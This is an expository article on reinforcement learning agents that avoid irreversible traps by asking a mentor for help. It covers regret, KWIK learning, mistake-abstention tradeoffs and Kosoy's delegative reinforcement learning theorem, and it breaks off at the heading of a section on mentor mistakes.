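# Agents that ask a mentor for help when they cannot rule out disaster

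## Why an agent cannot learn safely on its own

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trying actions and shifting towards those that earn more reward. Nobody tells it which actions are right, so it can discover that an action is fatal only by taking it. This way of learning works well when mistakes do little harm, but badly in surgery or in flying an expensive aircraft, where a single mistake can be irreversible. One remedy is to give the agent a mentor, a trusted person or program that can choose an action in its place, and to let the agent decide when to ask for help. Researchers try to prove how safe such agents are, how well they perform and how often they must ask.

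### States, rewards and regret

The usual model is the Markov decision process, or MDP, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state from the present state and action alone. A policy specifies which action the agent takes in each state, or the probability of taking each one. The standard definition in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2020) also includes a discount factor γ, which sets how much future rewards count in the present decision. A reward n steps away is multiplied by γⁿ.

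*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) illustrates the problem with a two-state example. The agent starts in state s₁, where it receives a reward of 1 at each step. Action a keeps it in s₁, while action b moves it permanently to s₂, where the reward is always 0. The best policy is to take a every time. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the rewards from that policy add up to 100, the same total as 100 undiscounted steps. An agent with a γ closer to 1 gives more weight to later rewards.

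State s₂ is a trap because it permanently lowers the reward the agent can obtain. Regret measures this loss as the gap between what a reference policy earns and what the agent earns while learning. Over T steps, the best policy earns T and an agent that starts with b earns 1, so the agent's regret against the best policy is T − 1.

Learning theorists ask for sublinear regret, which grows more slowly than the number of steps T, so that the average loss per step goes to zero. They do not ask for zero regret because an agent must make some mistakes to find out what works. The standard case is the bandit problem, a row of K slot machines with unknown payouts. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) restates the known result that worst-case regret in this problem is at least of the order of √(KT). With four machines, and ignoring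 constants, that is 200 after ten thousand steps and 2,000 after a million, so the average loss per step falls from 0.02 to 0.002. If regret is linear, the average loss per step does not go to zero, and in that sense the agent never learns.

### Two worlds that look the same

Now suppose the agent does not know which action is which. Kosoy adds a second world, identical except that a and b are swapped, so b is safe and a leads to the trap. The two worlds look the same at the first step, so any learning algorithm takes b with the same probability p in both, and a with probability 1 − p. Its expected regret is at least p(T − 1) in the first world and at least (1 − p)(T − 1) in the second. These bounds add up to T − 1, so in at least one of the worlds the expected regret is at least (T − 1)/2, which is linear in T.

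This argument applies however good the algorithm is. After one step the learner knows exactly which world it is in, but that same step causes the loss, and the learner gets no second attempt in which to use what it learned. On a slot machine, by contrast, a bad pull wastes only that pull, and the learner can use what it learned on the next one.

Refusing to experiment does not help either. Suppose the agent also has a third action that is safe in both worlds and gives a reward of 0.1. An agent that always takes this action never enters the trap, but it gets 0.9 less reward per step than the best policy, so its regret is also linear. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls this dilemma the "Heaven or Hell" problem. The agent cannot neglect an untried action that might lead to paradise, but it cannot risk taking it either,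 because it might lead to disaster. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (Hutter, 2000) gave an earlier version of the example, with a pair of environments in which the agent's first output sends it to heaven or to hell, and concluded that no single system can do well in both.

### How the usual theory gets around it

Most theorems about reinforcement learning nevertheless guarantee sublinear regret, because they use one of several assumptions that rule out the two-world case.

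The most common assumption is that the agent can get from any state to any other. A Markov decision process (MDP) with this property is called "communicating". *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) calls the same property ergodicity and informally describes it as a world where "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". Under this assumption, the agent can explore simply by favouring whatever it has rarely tried. The R-MAX algorithm, for instance, adds the largest possible reward as a bonus to every transition the agent does not yet know well. In a world with traps, this bonus draws the agent towards them. Regret bounds for MDPs typically rely on the same assumption, because they contain the diameter, which is the time the agent needs to travel between the two states that are hardest to connect. A trap makes the diameter infinite, so the bound no longer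 limits the agent's regret.

Moldovan and Abbeel consider the assumption unrealistic for most physical systems, which would break before the agent had explored much; their robot helicopter cannot recover on its own after a crash. They propose restricting exploration to policies that keep the agent able to return to its home state with at least a chosen probability. Deciding whether any such policy exists is NP-hard in general, so they substitute a stricter condition that a computer can check efficiently. Their method is an advance when the agent starts with an informative belief about how the world responds to its actions. But in the two-world case, with even odds on each world, every first move leaves the agent a one-half chance of being able to return, so no move meets a required safety of 0.9.

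Another way to avoid the problem is to divide time into episodes and return the agent to the start after each one. If an episode lasts ten steps, an agent that opens with b loses nine units of reward, returns to s₁ and never takes b again. Its total regret stays at nine however many episodes follow. This setup fits a game or a faithful simulator. Kosoy objects that it does not fit tasks such as surgery or steering a spacecraft, where a simulation misses some details of the physical world, so the agent has to learn partly on the real object, which nobody can reset.

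The least obvious way around the problem is to compare the agent with the best that anyone could still do from its current situation, instead of with a policy that never fell into the trap. Hutter proposed a criterion of this kind after presenting the heaven-and-hell example. It requires the fraction of wrong decisions along the agent's own history to go to zero. The fatal choice then counts as one wrong decision, which Hutter thought fairer because the agent had too little information to choose correctly.

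Leike and colleagues prove a theorem showing that an agent can meet such a criterion even after falling into a trap. They study Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws one environment at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and draws again. In a very wide range of environments, including those with traps, the expected gap between the agent's value and the optimal value goes to zero, with both values measured from the agent's own history. In the two worlds with even odds, Thompson sampling picks the wrong world half the time and walks into the trap. From there, the agent's value and the optimal value are both 0, so there is no gap between them. To prove sublinear regret in the ordinary sense, Leike and colleagues need the extra assumption that the agent can recover from its errors, and they describe this assumption as unavoidable.

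Hutter's point about fairness is a good one for grading a learner's intelligence, but it has no bearing on whether the patient survives. Kosoy goes further and observes that algorithms designed for sublinear regret in the forgiving sense, over sufficiently general environments, eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they set aside a phase for trying actions at random. Their regret guarantee depends on that same phase.

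### Asking for help

If the agent cannot tell the two worlds apart before acting, it needs knowledge from another source. Kosoy names two options: engineers can write down what they know as a formal specification, or a human can take part while the agent learns. The second often looks more practical because much human knowledge is intuitive and hard to formalise.

The idea of instructing a learning program goes back to John McCarthy's "Advice Taker" of 1959. Clouse and Utgoff (1992) described an early scheme for reinforcement learning in *A Teaching Method for Reinforcement Learning*. A human mentor watched the agent and supplied an action whenever the mentor thought it necessary. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that such schemes have no rule for when the mentor should step in, and that constant watching takes time and money.

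Jeffery Clouse then let the learner decide when to get help. Clouse's 1996 dissertation, *On integrating apprentice learning and reinforcement learning*, was about combining the two kinds of learning. In 1997 Clouse published a method called "ask for help". When the agent asks, the mentor names the action it would take in the present state, and the agent takes that action and learns from the reward as if it had chosen the action itself. Clouse tried two rules for asking. Under the first, the agent asked on a fixed percentage of steps, spread evenly over training. Under the second, it asked when its estimates of the long-run reward of each action were close together, which was taken to mean that it had no clear favourite. García and Fernández point out that the second rule works poorly in mazes, where most moves are about equally good and close estimates therefore do not show uncertainty.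 A more serious problem for safety is that an agent's estimates can be far apart and all wrong, in which case it does not ask for help.

Later theorists kept the protocol but replaced the rule. At each step the agent observes the state and decides whether to query the mentor. If it doesn't, it acts on its own. If it does, the mentor chooses an action, and the agent observes the choice and its result. Kosoy treats delegation as an extra action that hands the step to the mentor, as do Cohen and Hutter (2020) in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. In the model of Plaut and colleagues, the mentor shows its action and the agent then takes its own. Maillard and colleagues (2019), in *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics*, instead let the learner specify a policy and request an external trial run of it. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated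 the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, use "mentor" rather than "expert" because their results do not require the mentor to be anywhere near optimal.

In the two-world problem, the agent needs to ask only once. The mentor takes a, and the agent concludes that a is safe and repeats it forever, with zero regret. But the agent can draw that conclusion only if it already knows that the mentor avoids traps. It therefore still needs prior knowledge, but about the mentor instead of the world, and people may be in a better position to supply that.

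Plaut and colleagues require both the agent's regret against the mentor and its number of queries to be sublinear, so that the share of steps on which it asks goes to zero. Both requirements are needed because an agent that always asks matches the mentor perfectly but never becomes self-sufficient, while one that never asks still faces the problem of the two worlds. They compare the agent and the mentor along separate paths from the same starting point, so an agent that ends up in hell while its mentor goes to heaven has regret T − 1. Kosoy measures regret against the optimal policy, which is a harder standard because a mentor can be perfectly safe but mediocre, and an agent that copies it on every step will be mediocre too.

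### Knowing when to ask

Many of these agents use Bayesian reasoning. The agent starts with a list of hypotheses about the world, or about the mentor's policy, and gives each a prior probability. After each observation, it multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the observation under that hypothesis, then rescales the results to sum to 1, which gives the posterior probabilities. Suppose the agent gives each of the two worlds a prior probability of 1/2 and believes that its mentor picks the safe action nine times in ten. If it sees the mentor choose a, the posterior probability that a is safe is 0.9. Whether that is enough to act on depends on how the agent weighs the remaining 0.1 probability that a is unsafe.

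This reasoning assumes realizability, meaning that the true environment is among the hypotheses the agent considers. If it is, and its prior probability is above zero, then with probability one its posterior does not converge to zero, so an agent that takes every surviving hypothesis seriously will keep taking the true one seriously. If the true environment is missing, the agent can become confident in a false one. Suppose that in a third world, a is harmless a hundred times and fatal the next. An agent that considers only the original two worlds takes a once, survives, becomes certain that a is safe and sees no reason to ask before step 101. Leike and colleagues allow a class as large as all computable environments, which makes realizability about as safe as the assumption can get, but nobody can compute with a class that large. Realizability about the mentor is a separate assumption, and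 it guarantees only that the agent can learn to predict the mentor, not that the mentor is any good.

Even a perfect mentor cannot always keep the agent safe. Suppose the agent meets a new state at every step, and in each one a separate coin toss has decided which of two actions is fatal. The mentor's answer in one state then carries no information about the next. Each time the agent acts without asking, it has an even chance of dying, and after ten such steps its chance of having survived is below one in a thousand. Yet the second demand requires it to act without asking on almost all steps. If only a few states kept recurring, the agent could ask once in each and remember the answers, but Plaut and colleagues argue that in the real world an agent will likely never see exactly the same state twice.

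So the agent needs a reason to apply the mentor's answer in one situation to another. García and Fernández relied on similarity in their earlier algorithms, which called the mentor when the distance to the nearest remembered state passed a threshold. They later judged that a sharp threshold might bring the mentor in too late, and made the probability of following its advice rise gradually as states became less familiar. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) distinguish two ways to justify applying an answer elsewhere in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. Bayesian inference links situations through hypotheses that cover many of them at once. An agent can use it to act pessimistically, by preparing for bad but still plausible hypotheses, but it becomes intractable in complex environments. Local generalization is the assumption that the mentor's action in one situation is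 almost as good in a similar one, and it requires only that the agent can measure how far apart two situations are.

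## A learner that may say "I don't know" but may never be wrong

The simplest way to use hypotheses to apply an answer from one situation to another involves no probabilities. The learner keeps a list of rules that could be true, crosses off those that the evidence contradicts, and makes a prediction only when all the remaining rules agree. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) built a framework around this idea, called KWIK. It deals with predictions rather than actions, which makes it a simple setting for studying how often a learner must ask for help if it may never be wrong.

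The learner starts with a set H of hypotheses, each of which assigns an output to every input. An adversary, standing for the worst case, picks one hypothesis as the truth and then presents inputs one at a time. For each input, the learner either predicts the output or answers "I don't know". A prediction must lie within a small distance ε of the true output. A single prediction outside that range makes the run a failure, and the probability of failure may not exceed a small number δ. After an "I don't know", the learner observes the true output, possibly with noise. After a prediction, it observes nothing. The learner is scored by how many times it answers "I don't know", and this number must stay below a fixed bound however long the run lasts. If a mentor supplies the outputs, each "I don't know" is a query to the mentor.

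The adversary matters because an agent's actions influence what it sees next, so a guarantee that held only for inputs from one fixed distribution would be of little use. The framework also assumes realizability, which means that the truth has to be in H.

Li and colleagues use a small navigation problem to show that an agent can fit all its data and still choose the wrong path. The agent repeatedly crosses a network by one of three paths. Each edge has three known numbers, and its cost is a weighted sum of them, with the same three unknown weights for every edge. The agent tries the middle path, which costs 13. Setting every weight to 1 fits all the costs it has seen but predicts a cost of 14 for the top path, which actually costs 12. An agent that trusts this fit therefore takes the middle path forever. A KWIK learner instead checks whether the observed costs determine the cost of each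 remaining edge. They don't for one edge on the top path, so it answers "I don't know" for that edge.

### Predicting only when all hypotheses agree

Li and colleagues give a method, which they call the enumeration algorithm, that works for any finite H when the observations contain no noise. The learner starts with a list of every hypothesis in H. For each input, if all the listed hypotheses predict the same output, the learner gives that prediction. If any two disagree, it answers "I don't know", observes the true output and crosses off every hypothesis that predicted something else.

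The true hypothesis never contradicts an observation, so it stays on the list, and any unanimous prediction is therefore correct. The learner says "I don't know" only when hypotheses on the list disagree. At least one of them must then be wrong, so each "I don't know" shortens the list by at least one. Since the list starts with |H| hypotheses and always keeps the true one, the learner makes no mistakes and says "I don't know" at most |H| − 1 times.

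The paper's example is a bar where one patron starts a fight whenever present, unless a second patron, the peacemaker, is there too. The learner must predict from each evening's group whether a fight will break out. With 20 patrons there are more than a million possible groups, and a learner that only memorised the outcome for each might have to ask about all of them. Because the enumeration algorithm knows the form of the rule in advance, it only has to consider the 20 × 19 = 380 ways to assign the two roles, and it asks at most 379 times.

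The learner must say "I don't know" more often when observations are noisy, because one observation is no longer enough to rule out a hypothesis. To learn the probability that a biased coin lands heads to within ε, with confidence 1 − δ, it must say "I don't know" about (1/(2ε²)) ln(2/δ) times. At 95% confidence, that is 185 times for an accuracy of 0.1 and 18,445 times for an accuracy of 0.01.

### One input in a hundred

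Suppose exactly one of 100 inputs has label 1 and the rest have label 0. There are 100 hypotheses, one for each input that could have label 1. A learner that is allowed to make mistakes can predict 0 until it is wrong. It is wrong at most once, because that mistake reveals which input has label 1.

A KWIK learner cannot predict 0 for an input it has not seen, because one hypothesis on its list still gives that input label 1, so it says "I don't know" and is told the label. In the worst case the label is 0, which rules out only that hypothesis, and the learner has the same problem with the next new input. After 99 admissions one hypothesis remains, and the learner can label the last input without asking. No learner that is never wrong can guarantee fewer admissions. *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, 2010) gives the general version, in which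 the inputs are strings of n bits. A learner that is allowed mistakes needs to make at most one, while a learner that may never be wrong may have to say "I don't know" 2ⁿ − 1 times, which is over a billion for strings of 30 bits.

Forbidding all error can therefore force the learner to ask a great many questions. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the label means. If label 1 marks a fatal action, even one mistake is unacceptable, and asking 99 questions may be justified. The learner also asks them only once, so in a million steps over the same 100 inputs, it asks on about one step in ten thousand.

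In *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions*, Zhang and Chaudhuri (2016) consider a learner that keeps receiving new inputs from an infinite set, at most one of which is exceptional. They prove that no finite number of "I don't know" answers is enough if the learner may never be wrong, while a learner allowed one mistake needs none. Knowing that danger is extremely rare does not help the learner that may never be wrong, because it still cannot tell which input is dangerous.

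A large set of hypotheses does not always require many questions, however, because the number depends on how much each answer rules out. Li and colleagues describe a learner that must predict the distance from each input, a point in the plane, to one hidden point. The hidden point could be in infinitely many places, yet the learner needs to say "I don't know" at most three times. Each answer places the hidden point on a circle around the input, and three circles whose centres do not lie on one line can meet in only one point.

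### Fewer questions in exchange for a few mistakes

Sayedi and colleagues asked how far the number of admissions falls if the learner may make up to k mistakes. When k = 1, the learner counts how many of the listed hypotheses predict each label for an input. If the minority contains fewer than √|H| hypotheses, it predicts the majority's label, and otherwise it answers "I don't know". Every admission removes at least √|H| hypotheses, so at most √|H| admissions can occur before the first mistake. A mistake means that the minority was right, which leaves fewer than √|H| hypotheses, so the enumeration algorithm can finish with fewer than √|H| further admissions. The total is at most 2√|H|, and adjusting the threshold along the way reduces it to about √(2|H|).

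If the learner may make k mistakes, the general bound on how often it says "I don't know" is (k + 1)|H|^(1/(k+1)). With 10,000 hypotheses, a learner that may never be wrong has to say it 9,999 times in the worst case. That falls to about 141 times if one mistake is allowed, 64 with two and 40 with three. A learner that always follows the majority of the remaining hypotheses never says "I don't know" and makes at most 13 mistakes, because each mistake at least halves the list. Sayedi and colleagues relate the problem to a puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall. Someone with one egg has to go up floor by floor, but a second egg lets them skip floors with the first, which cuts the worst case for 100 floors to 14 drops.

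Allowing the first mistake thus reduces the number of "I don't know" answers by far the most, but this doesn't help an agent whose first mistake is fatal. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) treats KWIK as the limiting case in which a mistake carries an infinite loss and an abstention, meaning a refusal to predict, carries a finite one. Sayedi and colleagues also assume that the learner sees the correct label after every round, even when it has made a prediction. A mentor who answers only on request doesn't supply the label after a prediction, so the agent would have to discover its mistakes from their consequences.

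Li and colleagues left open what to do when the truth lies outside H. Zhang and Chaudhuri give part of the answer, for inputs with two possible labels. They let the truth differ from some hypothesis in H on at most l inputs, and show that even when H has a single member, an adversary can force a learner that guarantees fewer than l mistakes to ask without limit. Suppose l = 1 and the only hypothesis is "always 0". Any new input could be the one exception, so a learner that may never be wrong has to keep asking until it finds the exception. Such a learner therefore needs realizability to limit its questions, since even one possible exception removes the limit. If H is finite and the learner may make at least l mistakes, the number of questions becomes finite again.

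More recent theorems allow some mistakes and bound how fast mistakes and abstentions grow together. *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (2021) keeps the KWIK rule that the learner sees a label only when it abstains, but does not assume realizability. It compares the learner with a competitor that may abstain regularly but makes few mistakes. Over T steps, the learner's mistakes and its abstentions beyond the competitor's are each at most roughly √T. Ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 1,000 of each in a million steps.

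*Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026) studies a stream of inputs from an unknown distribution into which an adversary inserts its own. Abstaining counts as an error only on genuine inputs. For any α between 0 and 1, some adversary forces the learner, over T steps, into either mistakes of order T^α or wrongful abstentions of order T^(1−α). At α = 0, the learner must either make at least a certain constant number of mistakes or abstain wrongly on a constant fraction of all steps. Abstaining that often would violate the second demand from the previous section, that the share of queries should go to zero.

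*Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (2026) works towards the best possible tradeoff between mistakes and abstentions. One step of its proof uses a reference strategy that abstains through a long opening stretch and whose number of mistakes grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, T. For the simplest classes of hypotheses, its bound still allows 215 mistakes in a million steps, which would be excellent for a spam filter but not for a surgical robot.

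### What an agent does with "I don't know"

Li and colleagues designed KWIK to explain why algorithms such as R-MAX explore efficiently. In an MDP with n states and m actions, the agent can treat each transition probability as a separate coin whose bias it must learn. It then says "I don't know" at most on the order of (n²m/ε²) ln(nm/δ) times. Each time, it gets its answer by taking the unknown action and observing what happens, not by asking a mentor.

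*Blending Autonomous Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning* (Walsh, Hewlett and Morrison, 2011) describes the usual way to make the agent try unknown actions, which is to have it plan as if each one led to an imaginary state with the highest possible reward. The agent then either does nearly as well as it could or runs into something unknown and learns from it. Because it can say "I don't know" only a limited number of times, it also takes a limited number of badly chosen steps.

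This is the same optimism that leads R-MAX into traps, and a predictor that is never wrong does not prevent it. In the two-world problem, the predictor rightly answers "I don't know" for both actions, and the planner then assumes both lead to the highest reward. Falling into the trap does not violate the agent's performance guarantee, which compares its policy only with the best one available from its current state. KWIK identifies what an agent does not know, but the agent's safety depends on how it acts on that information.

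A mentor is another source of answers. *Generalizing Apprenticeship Learning across Hypothesis Classes* (Walsh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2010) lets the agent attempt an episode on its own. If the mentor believes it has a better policy, it demonstrates the task from the same starting state, and the agent observes every action, transition and reward. The number of useful demonstrations stays polynomial in the size of the problem if either a KWIK learner or a learner allowed a limited number of mistakes can learn how the environment works. The second condition covers many problems too hard for an agent alone. The standard example is a combination lock with n two-way switches, which an agent alone may need 2ⁿ tries to open. With a mentor, it needs at most n demonstrations.

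The method also worked in practice. In a simulated taxi task on a five-by-five grid, the agent needed between four and seven demonstrations. A Lego robot learned a physical version of the task from five demonstrations when it already knew how walls affected its movements, and from ten when it had to learn that too.

These agents can tolerate mistakes because each episode ends and the next starts afresh. The mentor steps in only after the agent has performed badly, which is too late if the agent has driven off a table. In one version, an agent that sees no way to reach its goal requests a demonstration by acting at random until the episode ends.

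Walsh, Hewlett and Morrison reduced the mentor's work further. Their agent tells the mentor before each episode how much reward it expects, and the mentor gives a demonstration only if this is well below what the mentor could earn. In a block-stacking task, the agent usually needed one demonstration to learn when each action was possible, and learned by itself how often the actions failed. The mentor deliberately leaves an overconfident agent to learn from its own mistakes. In the two-world problem, an agent that expected the highest reward from the fatal action would therefore get no help before taking it.

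## Delegating when any surviving hypothesis says the mentor would avoid the action

An agent built on KWIK may try an unknown action itself, but in delegative reinforcement learning the agent lets the mentor take that step. Kosoy (2017) proved a first version of the theorem in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, posted on an online forum, and the 2019 paper made its constants explicit. The agent again keeps a list of hypotheses, and it acts alone only when, under every one of them, the mentor might take the same action in the same state. The hypotheses can differ on everything else, including what the action does.

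### A mentor who is safe but may be mediocre

Unless the mentor avoids danger, the agent cannot infer from the mentor's choices that an action is safe. Kosoy therefore starts by defining an acceptable mentor.

The definition uses a normalized value, which is 1 − γ times the discounted sum of rewards. It lies between 0 and 1, and an agent that earns 1 at every step has value 1 whatever γ is. The long-run value of a state is the limit of the best attainable value as γ approaches 1. In the first of the two worlds from the opening section, the long-run value is 1 before the trap and 0 inside it.

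An action is safe if it preserves this long-run value in expectation. Wasting a hundred steps is safe because they become a negligible share of an ever longer future. An action with a one-in-a-million chance of permanent breakdown is unsafe if another action avoids the risk without any lasting loss.

A mentor is ε-sane if, in every state, it takes only safe actions and takes some long-run optimal action with probability greater than ε. "Long-run optimal" means optimal for every discount factor γ close enough to 1. With ε = 0.01, the mentor may take a safe but suboptimal action almost 99% of the time. At a row of slot machines, where no pull does lasting harm, even a mentor that pulls levers at random is sane.

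### The rule for delegating

Each of the N hypotheses describes how the world responds to actions and how the mentor behaves. Under each hypothesis, the mentor is ε-sane for that world. The agent knows the reward in every state and gives all hypotheses the same prior probability.

The algorithm divides time into intervals of T steps. At the start of each interval, it samples one hypothesis from the posterior, as in Thompson sampling, and adopts a policy that is long-run optimal under that hypothesis. Before each step, it computes the probability that the mentor would take the intended action under each surviving hypothesis. If any of these probabilities is zero, the agent delegates to the mentor. Otherwise it acts by itself. This check uses only the agent's own hypotheses, so it takes none of the mentor's time.

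After each step, the agent updates its posterior on the new state and, if it delegated, on the mentor's choice. It then discards every hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η and rescales the probabilities of the rest. If it discards the hypothesis it was following, for the rest of the interval it takes any action that the mentor might take under every remaining hypothesis, and delegates if there is none.

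As long as the true hypothesis survives, the agent cannot take an unsafe action. Any action it takes alone has positive probability under the true description of the mentor, and a sane mentor gives positive probability only to safe actions. Delegated steps are also safe because the mentor chooses the action.

The remaining danger is that the agent discards the true hypothesis. Each hypothesis has a probability below η of being true when the agent discards it, and the agent can discard at most N − 1 of the N hypotheses while keeping at least one. Averaged over the prior, the chance of discarding the true hypothesis is therefore at most η(N − 1), which is 1% for two hypotheses and η = 0.01.

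The agent accepts this risk because a very unlikely hypothesis could otherwise keep it asking for a very long time. Suppose that under hypothesis A, action a is best, and the mentor takes it one time in ten and a harmless action c the rest of the time. Under hypothesis B, a is fatal and the mentor always takes c. If B is true, the agent sees the mentor take c at every delegation, which lowers the odds of A by only a tenth each time. Starting from even odds, the probability of A falls below 1% after 44 delegations but never reaches zero, so without a threshold the agent would occasionally draw A and ask about a again.

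### Two worlds with a harmless third action

The two-world problem illustrates the rule. Action a is safe in the first world, and b is safe in the second. As before, a third action, c, is safe in both and earns 0.1. The mentor chooses with equal probability between a and c in the first world, and between b and c in the second.

Suppose the agent draws the first world and intends to take action a. It delegates because the second world, in which the mentor never takes a, is still on its list. If the mentor takes c, the agent learns nothing, because c was equally likely in both worlds. If the mentor takes a, the agent rules out the second world and from then on takes a without asking. The agent likewise delegates if it draws the second world.

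Each delegation reveals which world is the true one with probability one half, so the agent delegates twice on average. The chance that it needs more than ten delegations is 1 in 1,024. The threshold has no effect here, because both worlds keep a probability of one half until the mentor's choice eliminates one.

On average, the mentor takes c once before revealing the truth, so the agent's total expected loss is 0.9. Left alone, the mentor would keep choosing at random between a good action and a mediocre one, earning an average of 0.55 per step. Over 10,000 steps, it would lose about 4,500 compared with the best policy.

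The agent can outperform its mentor because it works out the best policy for each hypothesis itself instead of imitating the mentor. It uses the mentor to learn which hypothesis is true and which actions are safe. A mentor who takes the best action one time in ten will complete a particular ten-step plan once in ten billion attempts on average, while an agent that has learned which hypothesis is true can complete it every time.

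This also explains why the mentor must sometimes take an optimal action. If the mentor took c at every step in both worlds, it would be perfectly safe, but the agent could never tell from the mentor's choices which world it was in. The agent would therefore keep delegating and earning 0.1 per step.

Kosoy points out that delegating on every step would not guarantee low regret either, because a sane mentor at the slot machines may keep pulling levers at random.

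### What the theorem guarantees

Regret here compares the normalized values of the optimal policy and the agent from the starting state, so falling into a trap counts in full. Averaged over the N hypotheses, Kosoy bounds the regret by a constant C times

ηN + t/T + √((1 − γ)T ln N / η) + (1 − γ)T(ln N / η²)(1/ε + |A|),

where |A| is the number of actions and t measures how costly a recoverable mistake can be, averaged over the hypotheses.

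The term ηN covers the chance of discarding the true hypothesis. The term t/T covers recoverable harm, since the agent may end each interval in a less convenient state than the best policy would have reached. Each such loss is about (1 − γ)t, and discounting makes all but about the first 1/((1 − γ)T) intervals negligible.

The square root covers reward lost by following a wrong hypothesis. This loss is limited because any difference in rewards between the wrong hypothesis and the true one also helps the agent identify the true one. The last term covers intervals in which the agent delegates and the mentor may choose a mediocre action.

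Longer intervals T reduce the second term but increase the last two, while a higher threshold η increases the first and reduces the last two. All four terms shrink at the same rate if η is proportional to (1 − γ)^(1/4) and T to (1 − γ)^(−1/4), which gives a normalized regret of order (1 − γ)^(1/4).

The bound on delegations depends on how much the agent learns from each one. Its uncertainty about which hypothesis is true, measured as entropy, starts at ln N. When the agent delegates because its hypotheses disagree about its intended action, it assigns probability at least η to hypotheses under which the mentor takes that action with probability above ε, and at least η to hypotheses under which the mentor never takes it. Watching the mentor's choice therefore reduces this uncertainty by at least order ηε on average. A similar argument covers delegations made after the agent has discarded the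 hypothesis it was following. Since the agent cannot remove more uncertainty than it started with, the expected number of delegations is at most of order ln N/(ηε), provided the agent keeps the true hypothesis.

For two hypotheses with η = 0.1 and ε = 0.3, the exact expression in Kosoy's proof gives a bound of about 57 delegations. The example above needs only two on average because half of the mentor's choices settle the question at once. The bound is higher because it also has to cover mentors whose choices reveal much less.

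With γ = 0.9999, the agent has an effective horizon of 10,000 steps. Ignoring constants, the interval length is 10, the threshold is 0.1, and the agent delegates about ten times. The normalized regret is 0.1, equivalent to losing the full reward on 1,000 of the 10,000 steps. Halving the regret requires a horizon 16 times as long, which doubles the number of delegations to about 20.

The theorem gives only a probabilistic bound on the number of delegations, which is weaker than a fixed limit. With the same constants ignored, the probability of more than K delegations is at most 0.1 + 10/K. For K = 100 this bound is 0.2, and it stays above 0.1 however large K is, because the theorem does not cover what an agent does after discarding the true hypothesis.

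An earlier post, *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied a harder problem in which the mentor knows the world and the reward function but the agent knows neither. Its regret grows as n^(2/3) over n steps, compared with n^(3/4) here. For 10,000 steps, those values are about 460 and 1,000. But Kosoy explains that the earlier result requires a mentor whose most likely choice is the optimal action, whereas an agent that sees the rewards can succeed with a mentor who rarely chooses it.

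### The cost of a longer list

These figures leave out a multiplier that grows quickly with the number of hypotheses. To guarantee low regret under every hypothesis, and not just on average, Kosoy multiplies (1 − γ)^(1/4) by

(N⁶ ln N · (1/ε + |A|)(t + 1))^(1/4),

and by the constant C. The table sets C to 1 and the product (1/ε + |A|)(t + 1) to 10, which is close to its value in the two-world example. Normalized regret cannot exceed 1, so a bound above 1 gives no information.

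| Hypotheses | Multiplier | Regret bound at γ = 0.9999 | Horizon for a bound of 0.1, at one step per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 0.46 | 51 days |
| 3 | 9.5 | 0.95 | 2.5 years |
| 10 | 69 | 6.9 | 7,300 years |
| 100 | 2,600 | 260 | 15 billion years |

At γ = 0.9999, the theorem gives a guarantee for two or three hypotheses but not for ten. A robot that is unsure about twenty separate yes-or-no facts has more than a million hypotheses.

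Part of this growth comes from the method of proof. Going from an average over the hypotheses to a guarantee for each one introduces a factor of N, and without that factor the bound for ten hypotheses is 0.69. The length of the list also affects the algorithm, because η must be below 1/N or the agent would discard every hypothesis at the start. With a longer list, the agent must therefore keep hypotheses with smaller probabilities, which can mean more delegations. The bounds are upper limits, and an agent may do far better if its mentor's choices are informative.

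Kosoy also extends the result to an infinite list of hypotheses, provided they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on and the mentor is ε-sane under each with the same ε. Normalized regret still goes to zero under every hypothesis as γ approaches 1. But the hypotheses don't share a common rate, so the result gives no horizon by which the agent will perform well. The agent must also know its horizon in advance, because γ determines both η and T.

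### Many small mistakes

Both versions of the theorem apply to worlds with finitely many states and actions. Kosoy expected them to extend to a much larger class, though not to every environment. A later section covers worlds with unlimited states.

In one counterexample, the agent can take action a or b as often as it likes, earning nothing, until it takes a third action that commits it. If it commits after 5,000 steps, it can receive rewards only during the next 5,000. In one world, the share of those later steps that give a reward equals the share of earlier steps on which the agent took a. In the other world, it equals the share on which the agent took b.

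In both worlds, the mentor tosses a coin to choose between a and b, and commits at the right time. Each wrong choice loses about one step's reward, which looks like a small, recoverable mistake, so the mentor counts as sane under a natural extension of the definition. But the mentor behaves the same way in both worlds until it commits, and by then about half the reward can no longer be earned, so no agent can learn in time whether it should have been taking a or b. The finite theorem excludes this case because the state would have to keep an unlimited count of past actions.

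The theorem covers worlds with irreversible mistakes. One proof assumes that every state is reachable from the start, and Michael Cohen suggested in a comment under Kosoy's post that this might limit the theorem to worlds where the agent can always return. But the assumption only excludes states that the agent could never enter. In the two-world problem, the agent can reach the trap from the start but cannot get back.

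### When the mentor makes a mistake

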